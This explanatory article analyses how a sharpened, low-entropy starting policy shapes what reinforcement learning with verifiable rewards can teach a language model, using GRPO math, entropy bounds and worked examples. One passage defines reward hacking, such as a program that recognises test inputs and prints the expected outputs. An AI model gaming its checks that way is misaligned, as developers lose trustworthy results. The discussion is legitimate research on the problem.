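# How a sharpened, low-entropy starting policy limits what reinforcement learning can reach

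## What is a sharpened, low-entropy starting policy?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the response ends. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the probabilities. The model produces several responses, a scoring rule gives each a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Developers apply RL late in a model's training, often to improve mathematics, programming and other reasoning.

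The starting policy is the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, from which RL begins. It is sharp, or low in entropy, when it puts most of its probability on a small set of responses. In this kind of training, the model learns only from responses it produces itself, and responses it rarely produces are rarely scored, so what RL can teach depends partly on the starting policy. A sharp policy can look like a better starting point because it gives its favoured answer more reliably, but researchers disagree about whether it also leads to a narrower search or a worse final model.

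### The model as a policy

In RL a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, as *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

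If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Any exact wording of a long answer is therefore unlikely, so it is more useful to add up the probabilities of all responses that do the same thing.

A model usually goes through several stages of training before RL. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. SFT still uses cross-entropy loss, which penalizes the model for giving the observed token a low probability, but Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) explain in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that SFT computes this loss only on the response tokens, given the prompt. Many developers add preference training, which raises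 the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the rejected one.

Models reach RL by different routes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents its route in unusual detail, with every intermediate checkpoint public. Training starts with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by a shorter stage on selected data and another on long documents, then SFT, preference training and RL. The release also includes a variant, RL-Zero, that goes straight from the base model to RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that began with SFT on a few thousand example conversations, then went through RL, more SFT and more RL. A "starting policy" may therefore be an untouched base model, a model after light or heavy SFT, or one that has already been through RL.

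### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

The RL stage needs a source of reward. In RL from human feedback, a second model trained on human judgements supplies it. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept that method's objective, replaced the reward model with a function that checks the response, and named the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The check might compare a final answer with the known one, or run a program against unit tests. In its common form RLVR maximises

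$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. The second term is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, to charge the policy for leaving a reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the price. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting policy, so a sharp start can enter the calculation twice, as the source of the samples and as the anchor. Some recipes omit the penalty; Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, treat it as optional.

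Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this objective. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight responses pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the passing responses and lowers it for those in the failing ones. The full objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, which limits how much one batch can change the policy.

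When all eight samples pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that such a group provides no gradient apart from the KL term. GRPO therefore needs the policy to produce samples with different rewards within a group.

### Token entropy and strategy entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Token entropy applies it to the next-token distribution at one position:

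$$H_t = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and entropy is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. Raising *e* to the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

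Most papers report the average of this quantity over all positions, responses and prompts, and call it policy entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, and uses "entropy collapse" for its fall towards zero during RL. The average hides large differences between tokens. As *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) describes, most tokens in a chain of reasoning have low entropy, since grammar and arithmetic leave little choice, while a small minority of "forking" tokens have high entropy. A change at those positions can redirect the whole argument while barely changing the average.

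What matters for exploration is often the spread over methods. Let $P(m \mid x)$ be the total probability of all responses that solve problem $x$ by method $m$. Strategy entropy is then

$$H_{\text{strategy}} = -\sum_{m} P(m \mid x) \ln P(m \mid x)$$

Two hypothetical models solving a quadratic equation show how token entropy and strategy entropy can differ. The first always factorises, so its strategy entropy is zero, but it varies its phrasing freely and averages 0.3 nats of entropy per token. The second uses its first token to choose factorising, completing the square or the quadratic formula with equal probability, then writes a fixed 200-token solution. Its strategy entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, but its average token entropy is only 1.10/200, or about 0.0055 nats. The second model therefore looks almost collapsed by the usual measure, average token entropy, even though it has the higher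 strategy entropy, which is the measure relevant to finding another route to the answer.

Strategy entropy is much harder to measure, because somebody has to decide when two solutions use the same method. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a proxy called "semantic entropy", which is computed from the frequency of short word sequences that mark planning steps. The paper argues that, as with the second imaginary model, next-token choices can be predictable in context while the lines of reasoning still vary.

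Neither measure reflects whether the varied responses are good. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, argue that wrong lines of reasoning vastly outnumber right ones, so a general increase in entropy tends to spread probability over different mistakes. They propose an "effective entropy" that sums $-\pi \ln \pi$ over correct responses only. They acknowledge that this number still combines how often the policy is right with how varied its right answers are.

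### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers often ask which problems a policy can solve given several attempts, so that they don't have to define a method. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, so pass@1 is average accuracy.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows how much a policy gains from repeated attempts. A policy that always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50% and the same pass@k for every $k$. A policy that solves each problem with probability 0.2 on each attempt has a pass@1 of only 20%, but its pass@10 is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Yue and colleagues use pass@k at large $k$ to measure how many problems a model can solve when given many attempts.

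Drawing exactly $k$ responses per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem, then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. With $n = 10$, $c = 2$ and $k = 5$, there are 252 possible sets and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252$, or 0.78. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed accuracy of 0.2 and compute $1 - 0.8^5$, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. It runs low on average, because errors in the observed accuracy do not cancel once the formula raises them to a power.

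Spread helps pass@k because only one of the $k$ attempts has to succeed, and repeating the same failure adds nothing. In mathematics, though, a response can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and more attempts mean more lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are harder in code that is checked by unit tests. At an astronomically large $k$, even random strings of tokens would solve everything, so pass@k is meaningful only at values of $k$ that people could actually run.

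### What sharpens a policy before RL

Sharpening means moving probability towards responses that were already likely. Lowering the sampling temperature is the purest case. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T = 0.5$, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.85 nats. The change doesn't depend on which answers are correct. If the 0.5 belonged to a wrong answer and the 0.3 to the right one, accuracy would fall from 30% to 24%.

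Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so it can be undone. But it can have a lasting effect if RL trains on the samples. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) states a theorem that, under REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, training on samples drawn below $T = 1$ lowers policy entropy in relative terms, and training on samples drawn above $T = 1$ has the opposite effect.

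SFT changes the weights to reduce cross-entropy, which is lowest at each position in an example when the observed token has a probability of one. With unlimited varied data, this would preserve the variety, because the best fit to a 60/40 mixture of methods is a 60/40 policy. But real fine-tuning sets are small and often hold a single response per prompt. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the resulting loss of variety to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of the range it had from pretraining. A first epoch, or pass through the data, may well teach responses that the base model seldom gave, which is not sharpening in the strict sense. Further epochs over the same examples mostly add probability to what the model has already learned to imitate. A later comparison of checkpoints covers how much that matters for RL.

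If every solution in the training set follows one template, more data will make the model learn that template more firmly. Short examples can also narrow a policy, because a solution that goes directly to the answer has no abandoned attempt or change of method for the model to imitate. If judges consistently favour one layout or line of argument, preference training moves probability towards it across many prompts.

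Earlier RL can also produce a sharpened starting policy. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) argue that many policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes GRPO, naturally reduce entropy during training. If a developer trains a model on mathematics and then on programming, the programming run starts from the policy that the mathematics run produced.

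### Three claims to test

A developer wants a sound proof or a working program, while the verifier checks a final answer or runs a set of tests. Its score is a proxy reward, which may differ from what the developer wants. Reward hacking is gaining the proxy reward without doing the intended task, such as by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a policy exploiting inaccuracies in the reward, and notes that most earlier work tries to limit it with a KL penalty. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a mathematical sketch of RL, compares a "faithful" solution with a "hacking" one and treats their probabilities before RL as a possible influence on which one training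 reinforces.

The worry about sharp starting policies combines three claims:

1. A sharp start earns more reward early in RL than a broader start does.
2. A sharp start narrows exploration, so that the policy samples fewer distinct methods and RL has fewer of them to reinforce.
3. A sharp start worsens the endpoint: the final model solves less than it would have from a broader start, or it hacks the reward more readily.

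Any of these can hold without the others. The early advantage depends on the favoured response being good, as the temperature example showed. Narrow exploration may do no harm if the favoured method is also the best available. A sharp policy that puts almost no probability on hacking might be safer than a broad one that tries many approaches, so the two halves of the third claim could even have opposite implications.

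Claims about the effect of sharpness are hard to test because sharpness rarely changes alone. Another round of SFT can make a model more accurate, better at following the required format and less varied in its outputs, all at once. If that model then does better or worse under RL, its entropy is only one of the possible causes.

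## Why does policy-gradient training favour what the starting model already does?

Part of the second claim, that a sharp start narrows exploration, follows from the training rule. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO estimate how small changes to each of the model's parameters would affect the average reward, then move the parameters in the direction that raises it. How far a response's probability moves depends on both how good the response is and how often the policy already produces it. A model with only a few possible strategies is simple enough to show both effects exactly.

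### Probability times advantage

Suppose a policy answers a single prompt by picking one of a few strategies. Each strategy $a$ earns a reward $r(a)$ and has an adjustable score $\theta_a$, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

The average reward is $J = \sum_b \pi(b)\, r(b)$. Raising $\theta_a$ slightly increases $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and takes probability from every other strategy $b$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Weighting those changes by the rewards gives

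$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\big[\,r(a) - J\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) builds its analysis on this expression. If two strategies have the same advantage but probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005, the first gets an update a hundred times as large.

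The factor $\pi(a)$ appears because training computes its updates from samples, so a strategy that supplies half the samples supplies half the terms in the sum. Geodesic explains that in the sampled version of the rule, a strategy's share of the batch replaces its probability.

### Two strategies with the same reward

Now suppose that strategies 1 and 2 both earn the highest available reward $r^*$, that some other strategy earns less, and that strategy 1 starts out likelier. Under gradient flow, which means training in infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, each logit changes at the rate above. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities is $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, so

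$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(2)} = \big[\pi(1) - \pi(2)\big]\,\big[r^* - J\big]$$

The second bracket is always positive, because a softmax policy keeps some probability on the worse strategy and $J$ therefore stays below $r^*$. The first bracket is positive at the start, so the ratio grows. The first bracket could stop being positive only if the two probabilities became equal, but until that moment the ratio would have been rising from a value above one, so it could not have reached one. The ratio of the likelier strategy's probability to that of the equally rewarded alternative therefore grows for as long as training lasts. This elementary proof is from the Geodesic post, which credits the first proof to Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

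The original proof uses the reciprocals $v_a = e^{-\theta_a}$. For two strategies with equal rewards, the difference $v_2 - v_1$ stays constant as both values shrink. If the starting probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, the logits can be chosen so that the reciprocals are 2.5 and 5. When $v_1$ has halved to 1.25, $v_2$ has fallen to 3.75, and the ratio of the probabilities has risen from 2 to 3.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how far this goes, but a conservation argument settles it in this simple setting. The updates to all the logits sum to zero, so the product of all the $v$'s is constant. The $v$'s of the worse strategies grow without limit, so the $v$ of at least one of the best strategies must fall to zero. The gaps between the best strategies' $v$'s are constant, so only the smallest can reach zero. Whichever of the best strategies began most likely therefore ends up with all the probability.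 This happens slowly, because the advantage of the best strategies vanishes as $J$ approaches $r^*$.

Ordinary gradient ascent on logits produces this outcome even though any mixture of the two strategies earns the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that natural gradient ascent, which rescales each step by how much it changes the distribution, preserves the ratio between equally good strategies. The rich-get-richer effect is therefore a property of the usual algorithms, not of reward maximisation in general.

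A language model can behave much like the simple model, even though it has logits for tokens rather than strategies and uses one set of weights for every prompt. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on an even mixture of two personas. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. RL on the A questions alone drove the probability of Alice to one. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the underlying questions were the same. Accuracy on B also fell to zero in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. RL had selected one of the behaviours learned in fine-tuning and discarded the other, which the model needed to answer B questions. The setting is artificial, and the two personas earned different rewards on the training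 questions, so the experiment supports the picture of RL as reweighting but doesn't test the equal-reward result.

### A better strategy that starts out rare

Favouring the more common strategy does more harm when the rarer one would earn more than when both earn the same. Suppose strategy A earns 0.6, strategy B earns 1.0 and failure earns 0, with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose also that fine-tuning has sharpened this policy by changing its weights so that the probabilities are squared and rescaled to sum to one, which is the same change that sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes.

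| | Broad start | Sharpened start |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.6 | 0.783 |
| Probability of B | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Probability of failure | 0.3 | 0.196 |
| Average reward | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Update to A's logit | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| Update to B's logit | 0.054 | 0.011 |
| Chance that a group of eight contains B | 57% | 16% |
| Training time until B overtakes A | 23 | 245 |

The sharpened policy scores better at the start because sharpening took more probability from failure than from B. B's advantage hardly changes (0.54 against 0.51), but its update is only a fifth as large, almost entirely because the policy picks B less often. The last row comes from solving the gradient flow numerically, with one unit of time corresponding to about one step at a learning rate of one. B eventually dominates in both cases, but takes about ten times as long from the sharpened start.

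From the sharpened start, B also loses probability at first, even though the update raises its logit. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, and A's logit is rising nearly eight times as fast. B falls from 2.2% to about 1.2% before it recovers. From the broad start, B's probability rises from the first step.

Mei and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three actions, which had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Their "good" start gave these actions probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and their "bad" start swapped the first two. The good start came close to the best policy within 100 steps. The bad one first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 steps to get away from it. Both starts have the same entropy because they contain the same three probabilities. They differ in whether the best action began with a higher probability than the second-best,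 and low entropy alone cannot show which is true of a given model.

### When a group of samples carries a signal

Real training replaces the exact average reward with an estimate. GRPO uses the mean of the group, so it learns from a prompt only when the rewards within the group differ. With rewards of 0 and 1 it is easy to work out how much they differ on average. Let $p$ be the chance that the policy passes a given prompt and $g$ the size of the group. If a share $m$ of the group passes, the variance of its rewards is $m(1-m)$. The expected value of $m$ is $p$, and that of $m^2$ is $p^2 + p(1-p)/g$. Subtracting gives

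$$\mathbb{E}[\text{variance}] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

Aphale and Liu (2026) derive this formula in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. For a group of eight, the expected variance is 0.22 when the policy passes half the time and 0.017 when it passes 2% of the time. These figures apply before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. After that division, every mixed group has a mean squared advantage of one, however few passes it contains, but mixed groups become rarer as $p$ falls.

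A group is all failures with probability $(1-p)^g$ and all passes with probability $p^g$. For eight samples and a small $p$ the second term is negligible, so the point at which half the groups teach nothing is where $(1-p)^8 = 1/2$:

$$p = 1 - 2^{-1/8} \approx 0.083$$

Below a success rate of 8.3%, most groups of eight contain only failures. By symmetry, above 91.7% most contain only passes, and those groups are just as uninformative. Aphale and Liu put the lower threshold at 15.9% for groups of four, 4.2% for sixteen and 2.1% for thirty-two.

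They argue that larger groups alone are not enough for a policy far below the threshold, since doubling the group size only halves the threshold. That seems a little too pessimistic. At a 2% success rate, 15% of groups of eight contain a pass, against 48% of groups of thirty-two. But the larger groups use four times as many samples, so the developer gets slightly fewer mixed groups for the same money. The signal also fades smoothly as the success rate falls past 0.083, with no sudden drop there.

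A sharp start matters here because $p$ is defined separately for each prompt. Suppose one policy always solves 20% of its prompts and never solves the rest, while another solves each prompt 20% of the time. Both have an average accuracy of 0.2, well above the threshold, but all the first policy's groups have zero variance, while 83% of the second's are mixed. Average accuracy, which Aphale and Liu compared with the threshold in their tests on a series of SFT checkpoints, can therefore overstate the signal when sharpening has pushed $p$ towards zero or one on individual prompts.

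Varied rewards don't guarantee that the group contains the best strategy, though. If the three-strategy rewards are treated as pass rates, so that A passes 60% of the time and B always passes, the expected reward variance is 0.217 for the broad start and 0.219 for the sharpened one. Both policies get plenty of signal, but from the sharpened start nearly all of it concerns whether A succeeded or failed. A developer who monitored only the spread of rewards would miss this problem.

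### How entropy limits the size of the gradient

The same loss of signal has a version in terms of entropy. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that for a softmax policy

$$\|\nabla J\| \le 2H$$

where the left side is the length of the gradient and $H$ is the policy's entropy. The proof has two steps. Since $-\ln x$ is at least $1-x$, entropy is at least $\sum_a \pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$. And the most that a change in the logits can move the probabilities is at most twice that same sum. A policy that puts nearly everything on one response therefore has almost no gradient, whether or not the response is right.

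Shen also gives a second bound, on how far the expected reward on a prompt can be from the best possible. When the gradient's norm is at most $\varepsilon$, this gap is at most $\varepsilon$ divided by a quantity proportional to the probability of the most likely optimal response. A small gradient therefore means that training is nearly done if that probability is large, but if it is tiny, the bound doesn't rule out training stalling far from the best reward.

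The first bound is loose in practice. $H$ is the total entropy over a whole response, not the per-token average that most papers report. A 500-token response that averages 0.3 nats per token has a total of 150, so the bound is 300, which excludes very little for a reward between zero and one. Even in the three-strategy example, the gradient has a length of 0.17 for the broad start and 0.13 for the sharpened one, while the bounds are 1.8 and 1.2. Near-zero entropy forces a near-zero gradient, which explains why a collapsed policy stops learning. The bound explains much less about a policy that is only moderately sharp, because higher entropy doesn't ensure a large gradient, let alone one that points towards a rare good answer.

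### What happens to answers nobody sampled

Training on a batch of samples also changes the probabilities of responses that were not in it. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han et al., 2026) studies this with a policy that chooses among several correct and several incorrect "modes", or types of answer, under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. With unlimited samples, the best policy multiplies each mode's starting probability by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the mode's advantage, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Every correct mode has the same positive advantage, so none loses probability and their relative proportions stay the same.

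With a batch of $G$ samples, the exponent becomes $N_i A/(\beta G)$, where $N_i$ is the number of times mode $i$ appeared. A mode that never appeared has an exponent of zero, so only the rescaling changes its probability. Suppose two correct modes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, and a wrong one has 0.2. A batch of eight contains six samples of the first correct mode and two of the wrong one. With GRPO's advantages and $\beta = 1$, a large value that makes the arithmetic easy, the common correct mode rises from 0.70 to 0.82 and the wrong one falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The rare correct mode falls from 0.10 to 0.076, although no sample counted against it. With unlimited samples, it would have risen to 0.12.

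Fan and colleagues show that this loss always occurs when every correct mode in the batch was already more likely than every incorrect one, as in a policy that is confident and mostly right. The effect reverses when the batch mainly penalises likely wrong answers, because the rescaling then returns probability to everything unsampled, including good answers. In this respect, a policy concentrated on a wrong answer is easier to correct than one concentrated on a passable answer, provided the group contains at least one success.

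This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum for each batch, but a real update moves only part of the way there. A mode missing from one batch may also appear in the next and gain probability. For the basic policy gradient without a KL penalty, sampled updates are correct on average. The lasting harm occurs because early luck changes what the policy samples afterwards, so its effects compound. In Geodesic's simulations, training runs began with two equally rewarded actions at equal probability, which exact gradients would have kept equal. The runs with sampled gradients drifted apart, and many ended up strongly favouring one action. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the spread between runs.

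The loss can spread to other prompts through shared weights. Fan and colleagues trained a toy classifier only on the class "Persian" and measured its accuracy on the related, held-out class "Siamese". Accuracy on "Siamese" fell, and it fell faster the more closely the experiment coupled the two classes. Larger groups of samples also sped up the decline, so sampling more does not fully prevent the loss.

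### Slow or impossible?

A softmax policy never gives any response a probability of exactly zero, so under exact gradients the starting policy cannot permanently exclude anything. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that gradient flow eventually moves all the probability onto the highest-reward strategies from any start. Mei and colleagues put a rate on it for ordinary finite steps. After $t$ steps with a suitable learning rate, when one action is uniquely best, the gap to the best possible reward is at most

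$$\frac{1}{c^2\, t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. Halving $c$ quadruples the number of steps needed for the same guarantee. In the three-strategy example $c$ is 0.1 from the broad start and about 0.012 from the sharpened one, which weakens the guarantee about seventyfold. The actual delay was tenfold, so the bound exaggerates, but the direction is right. Mei and colleagues also prove that the $1/t$ rate cannot be improved without changing the method.

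For tasks that involve a sequence of decisions, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports a worst case in which softmax policy gradient needs exponential time or longer just to bring its gap to optimal performance down to a constant. The difficulty arises when the best action's probability comes close to zero.

These results assume exact gradients, which no developer has. Mei and colleagues leave noisy gradients to later work and warn that with noise even a uniform start is not enough. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies sampled rewards in a setting closer to a language model, where the policy writes $N$ tokens, choosing each from $k$ options, and each prompt has one correct response. If the starting policy gives that response with probability $\alpha$, the number of responses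 the verifier must score grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If the starting policy is little better than uniform guessing, $\alpha$ is around $k^{-N}$, and the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. In the paper's simulation, correct responses that started with a probability near zero stayed near zero throughout training.

Requiring one exact response is strict, since a real problem usually has many acceptable solutions and their probabilities add up. The result also depends on the reward arriving only at the end. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that the exponential scaling disappears when a process reward checks each token as the model writes it, because the policy then needs a reasonable chance of producing the right next token rather than the whole response.

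More sharpening makes a rare strategy slower to find, until finding it is practically impossible. In the three-strategy example, the broad starting policy takes 10 samples on average to produce B for the first time. Squaring the probabilities once raises that to 46, squaring them again raises it to about 1,400, and a third squaring raises it to about 1.7 million. B is still the best strategy, and exact gradients would still find it, but if B appears only once in 1.7 million samples on a prompt, most training runs would end without ever scoring it.

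## What does maximum-entropy reinforcement learning say about a narrow start?

Ordinary policy gradients maximise only reward, which is part of why they are slow to find a rare strategy. Maximum-entropy RL adds a second goal, keeping the policy random. In theory, the best policy under the combined objective doesn't depend on the starting policy. The KL penalty in the usual RLVR objective has almost the same formula, but the best policy under it retains the starting policy's bias toward particular outputs.

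### The objective and its best policy

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, add an entropy term to the reward at every step:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much reward a nat of entropy is worth. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the objective becomes that of ordinary RL.

With a single step, the best policy has a simple form. Let $p(a) = e^{r(a)/\alpha}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. Then $r(a) = \alpha \ln p(a) + \alpha \ln Z$, and putting this into the objective gives

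$$J(\pi) = \alpha \ln Z - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = p$. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/\alpha}}$$

This formula does not include the starting policy. Two strategies with the same reward end up equally likely, whereas exact policy gradients on reward alone widen any initial gap between their probabilities.

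The exponential form is older than its use in deep RL. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to infer rewards from behaviour, with GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their model assigns equal probability to routes with equal reward, and exponentially higher probability to routes with higher reward. They contrast it with a model that sets the probability of each turn at a junction according to the best reward still obtainable after it. If one of three equally good routes branches off at the first junction and the other two separate later, the junction-by-junction model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third.

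In a language model, the routes are responses and the junctions are token choices. Because only the choice of tokens is random, the expected token entropies add up to the entropy of the whole response, and the formula above applies with a whole response as $a$. The formula gives equal probability to responses with equal reward, so a method that can be worded in more ways gets more probability in total. If one method has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 100, and all of them earn the same reward, the first method gets ten times the probability of the second.

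### What changes with a KL penalty

Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards the starting policy $\pi_0$ changes the best policy to

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The derivation uses the same substitution and appears in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026). If $\pi_0$ is uniform over $N$ responses, the KL divergence equals $\ln N - H(\pi)$, so the penalty becomes an entropy bonus plus a constant. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty towards a policy that gives every response the same probability.

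Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. They defend the penalty by arguing that reward maximisation alone leaves probability only on the highest-scoring sequences, even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward. The penalty preserves the original model's variety, but a sharpened starting policy is a confident prior with little variety to preserve.

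The prior's effect is easiest to see in the odds between two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(1)}{\pi^*(2)} = \frac{\pi_0(1)}{\pi_0(2)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

Suppose response 1 earns a reward of 1.0 and starts with a probability of 10⁻⁶, while response 2 earns 0.8 and starts at 0.5. At $\beta = 0.05$ the exponential is $e^4$, or about 55. This multiplies the odds of response 1 against response 2 by 55, but only raises them from 1 to 500,000 to about 1 to 9,200. If the two responses had started with equal probability, the odds would have been about 55 to 1 in favor of response 1.

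The two responses become equally likely only when $\beta$ is $0.2/\ln(500{,}000)$, or about 0.015. Squaring the starting probabilities to sharpen the policy doubles the logarithm of their ratio, which halves this value to about 0.0076. A sharper start therefore requires a weaker penalty before a better but initially rarer response can become the more likely one.

The three-strategy example from the previous section shows the same thing with less extreme numbers. The reward is 0.6 for strategy A, 1.0 for strategy B and 0 for failure, and both coefficients are 0.2.

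| | Entropy bonus, any start | KL penalty, broad start | KL penalty, sharpened start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 12% | 44% | 82% |
| Probability of B | 88% | 55% | 17% |
| Probability of failure | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Average reward | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Sharpening the starting policy reverses which strategy the KL-penalised optimum favours. Each of these policies is already the best under its objective, so the loss of reward comes from the objective itself, and longer training, larger groups of samples or a better optimiser would not recover it.

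Recipes that omit the penalty avoid this particular problem. With $\beta = 0$, the best policies put all their probability on the highest-reward responses, whatever the starting policy. The starting policy affects the result only through the path training takes. A very small $\beta$ is similar, although training must still sample a one-in-a-million response before reinforcing it.

With rewards of 0 or 1, correct responses keep their starting proportions relative to one another at the optimum, as noted in the previous section. The section on the range of problems a model can solve covers a theorem about pass@k that builds on this fact.

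### Why randomness helps training

Petrenko and colleagues note that every finite task has an optimal deterministic policy, so the case for entropy rests largely on how it helps training reach one. In the three-strategy example, the entropy bonus adds $-\alpha \ln \pi(a)$ to each strategy's reward, and the rarest strategy gets the largest bonus. From the sharpened start with $\alpha = 0.2$, the bonus raises the first update to B's logit from 0.011 to 0.025 and lowers the update to A's from 0.085 to 0.030. B's probability then increases from the first step instead of falling at first.

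In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues tested whether entropy helps even without sampling noise. They used exact gradients to train an agent on a five-by-five grid with a larger reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. About 25% of random starting policies ended at the smaller reward without an entropy bonus, and none did with a bonus that shrank during training.

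Ahmed and colleagues then evaluated policies along a straight line between the two solutions and found that those in between performed poorly. When they added the entropy bonus and made the policies more random, performance changed smoothly along the line, and in some cases it rose all the way from one solution to the other. This is what people mean when they say that entropy smooths the optimisation landscape.

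The effect varied between tasks. In two simulated walking tasks, Hopper and Walker, training with more random actions produced final rewards two to eight times as high as those from training with nearly deterministic actions. In a third task, HalfCheetah, the final rewards were about the same. These policies had only hundreds of parameters, and Ahmed and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative.

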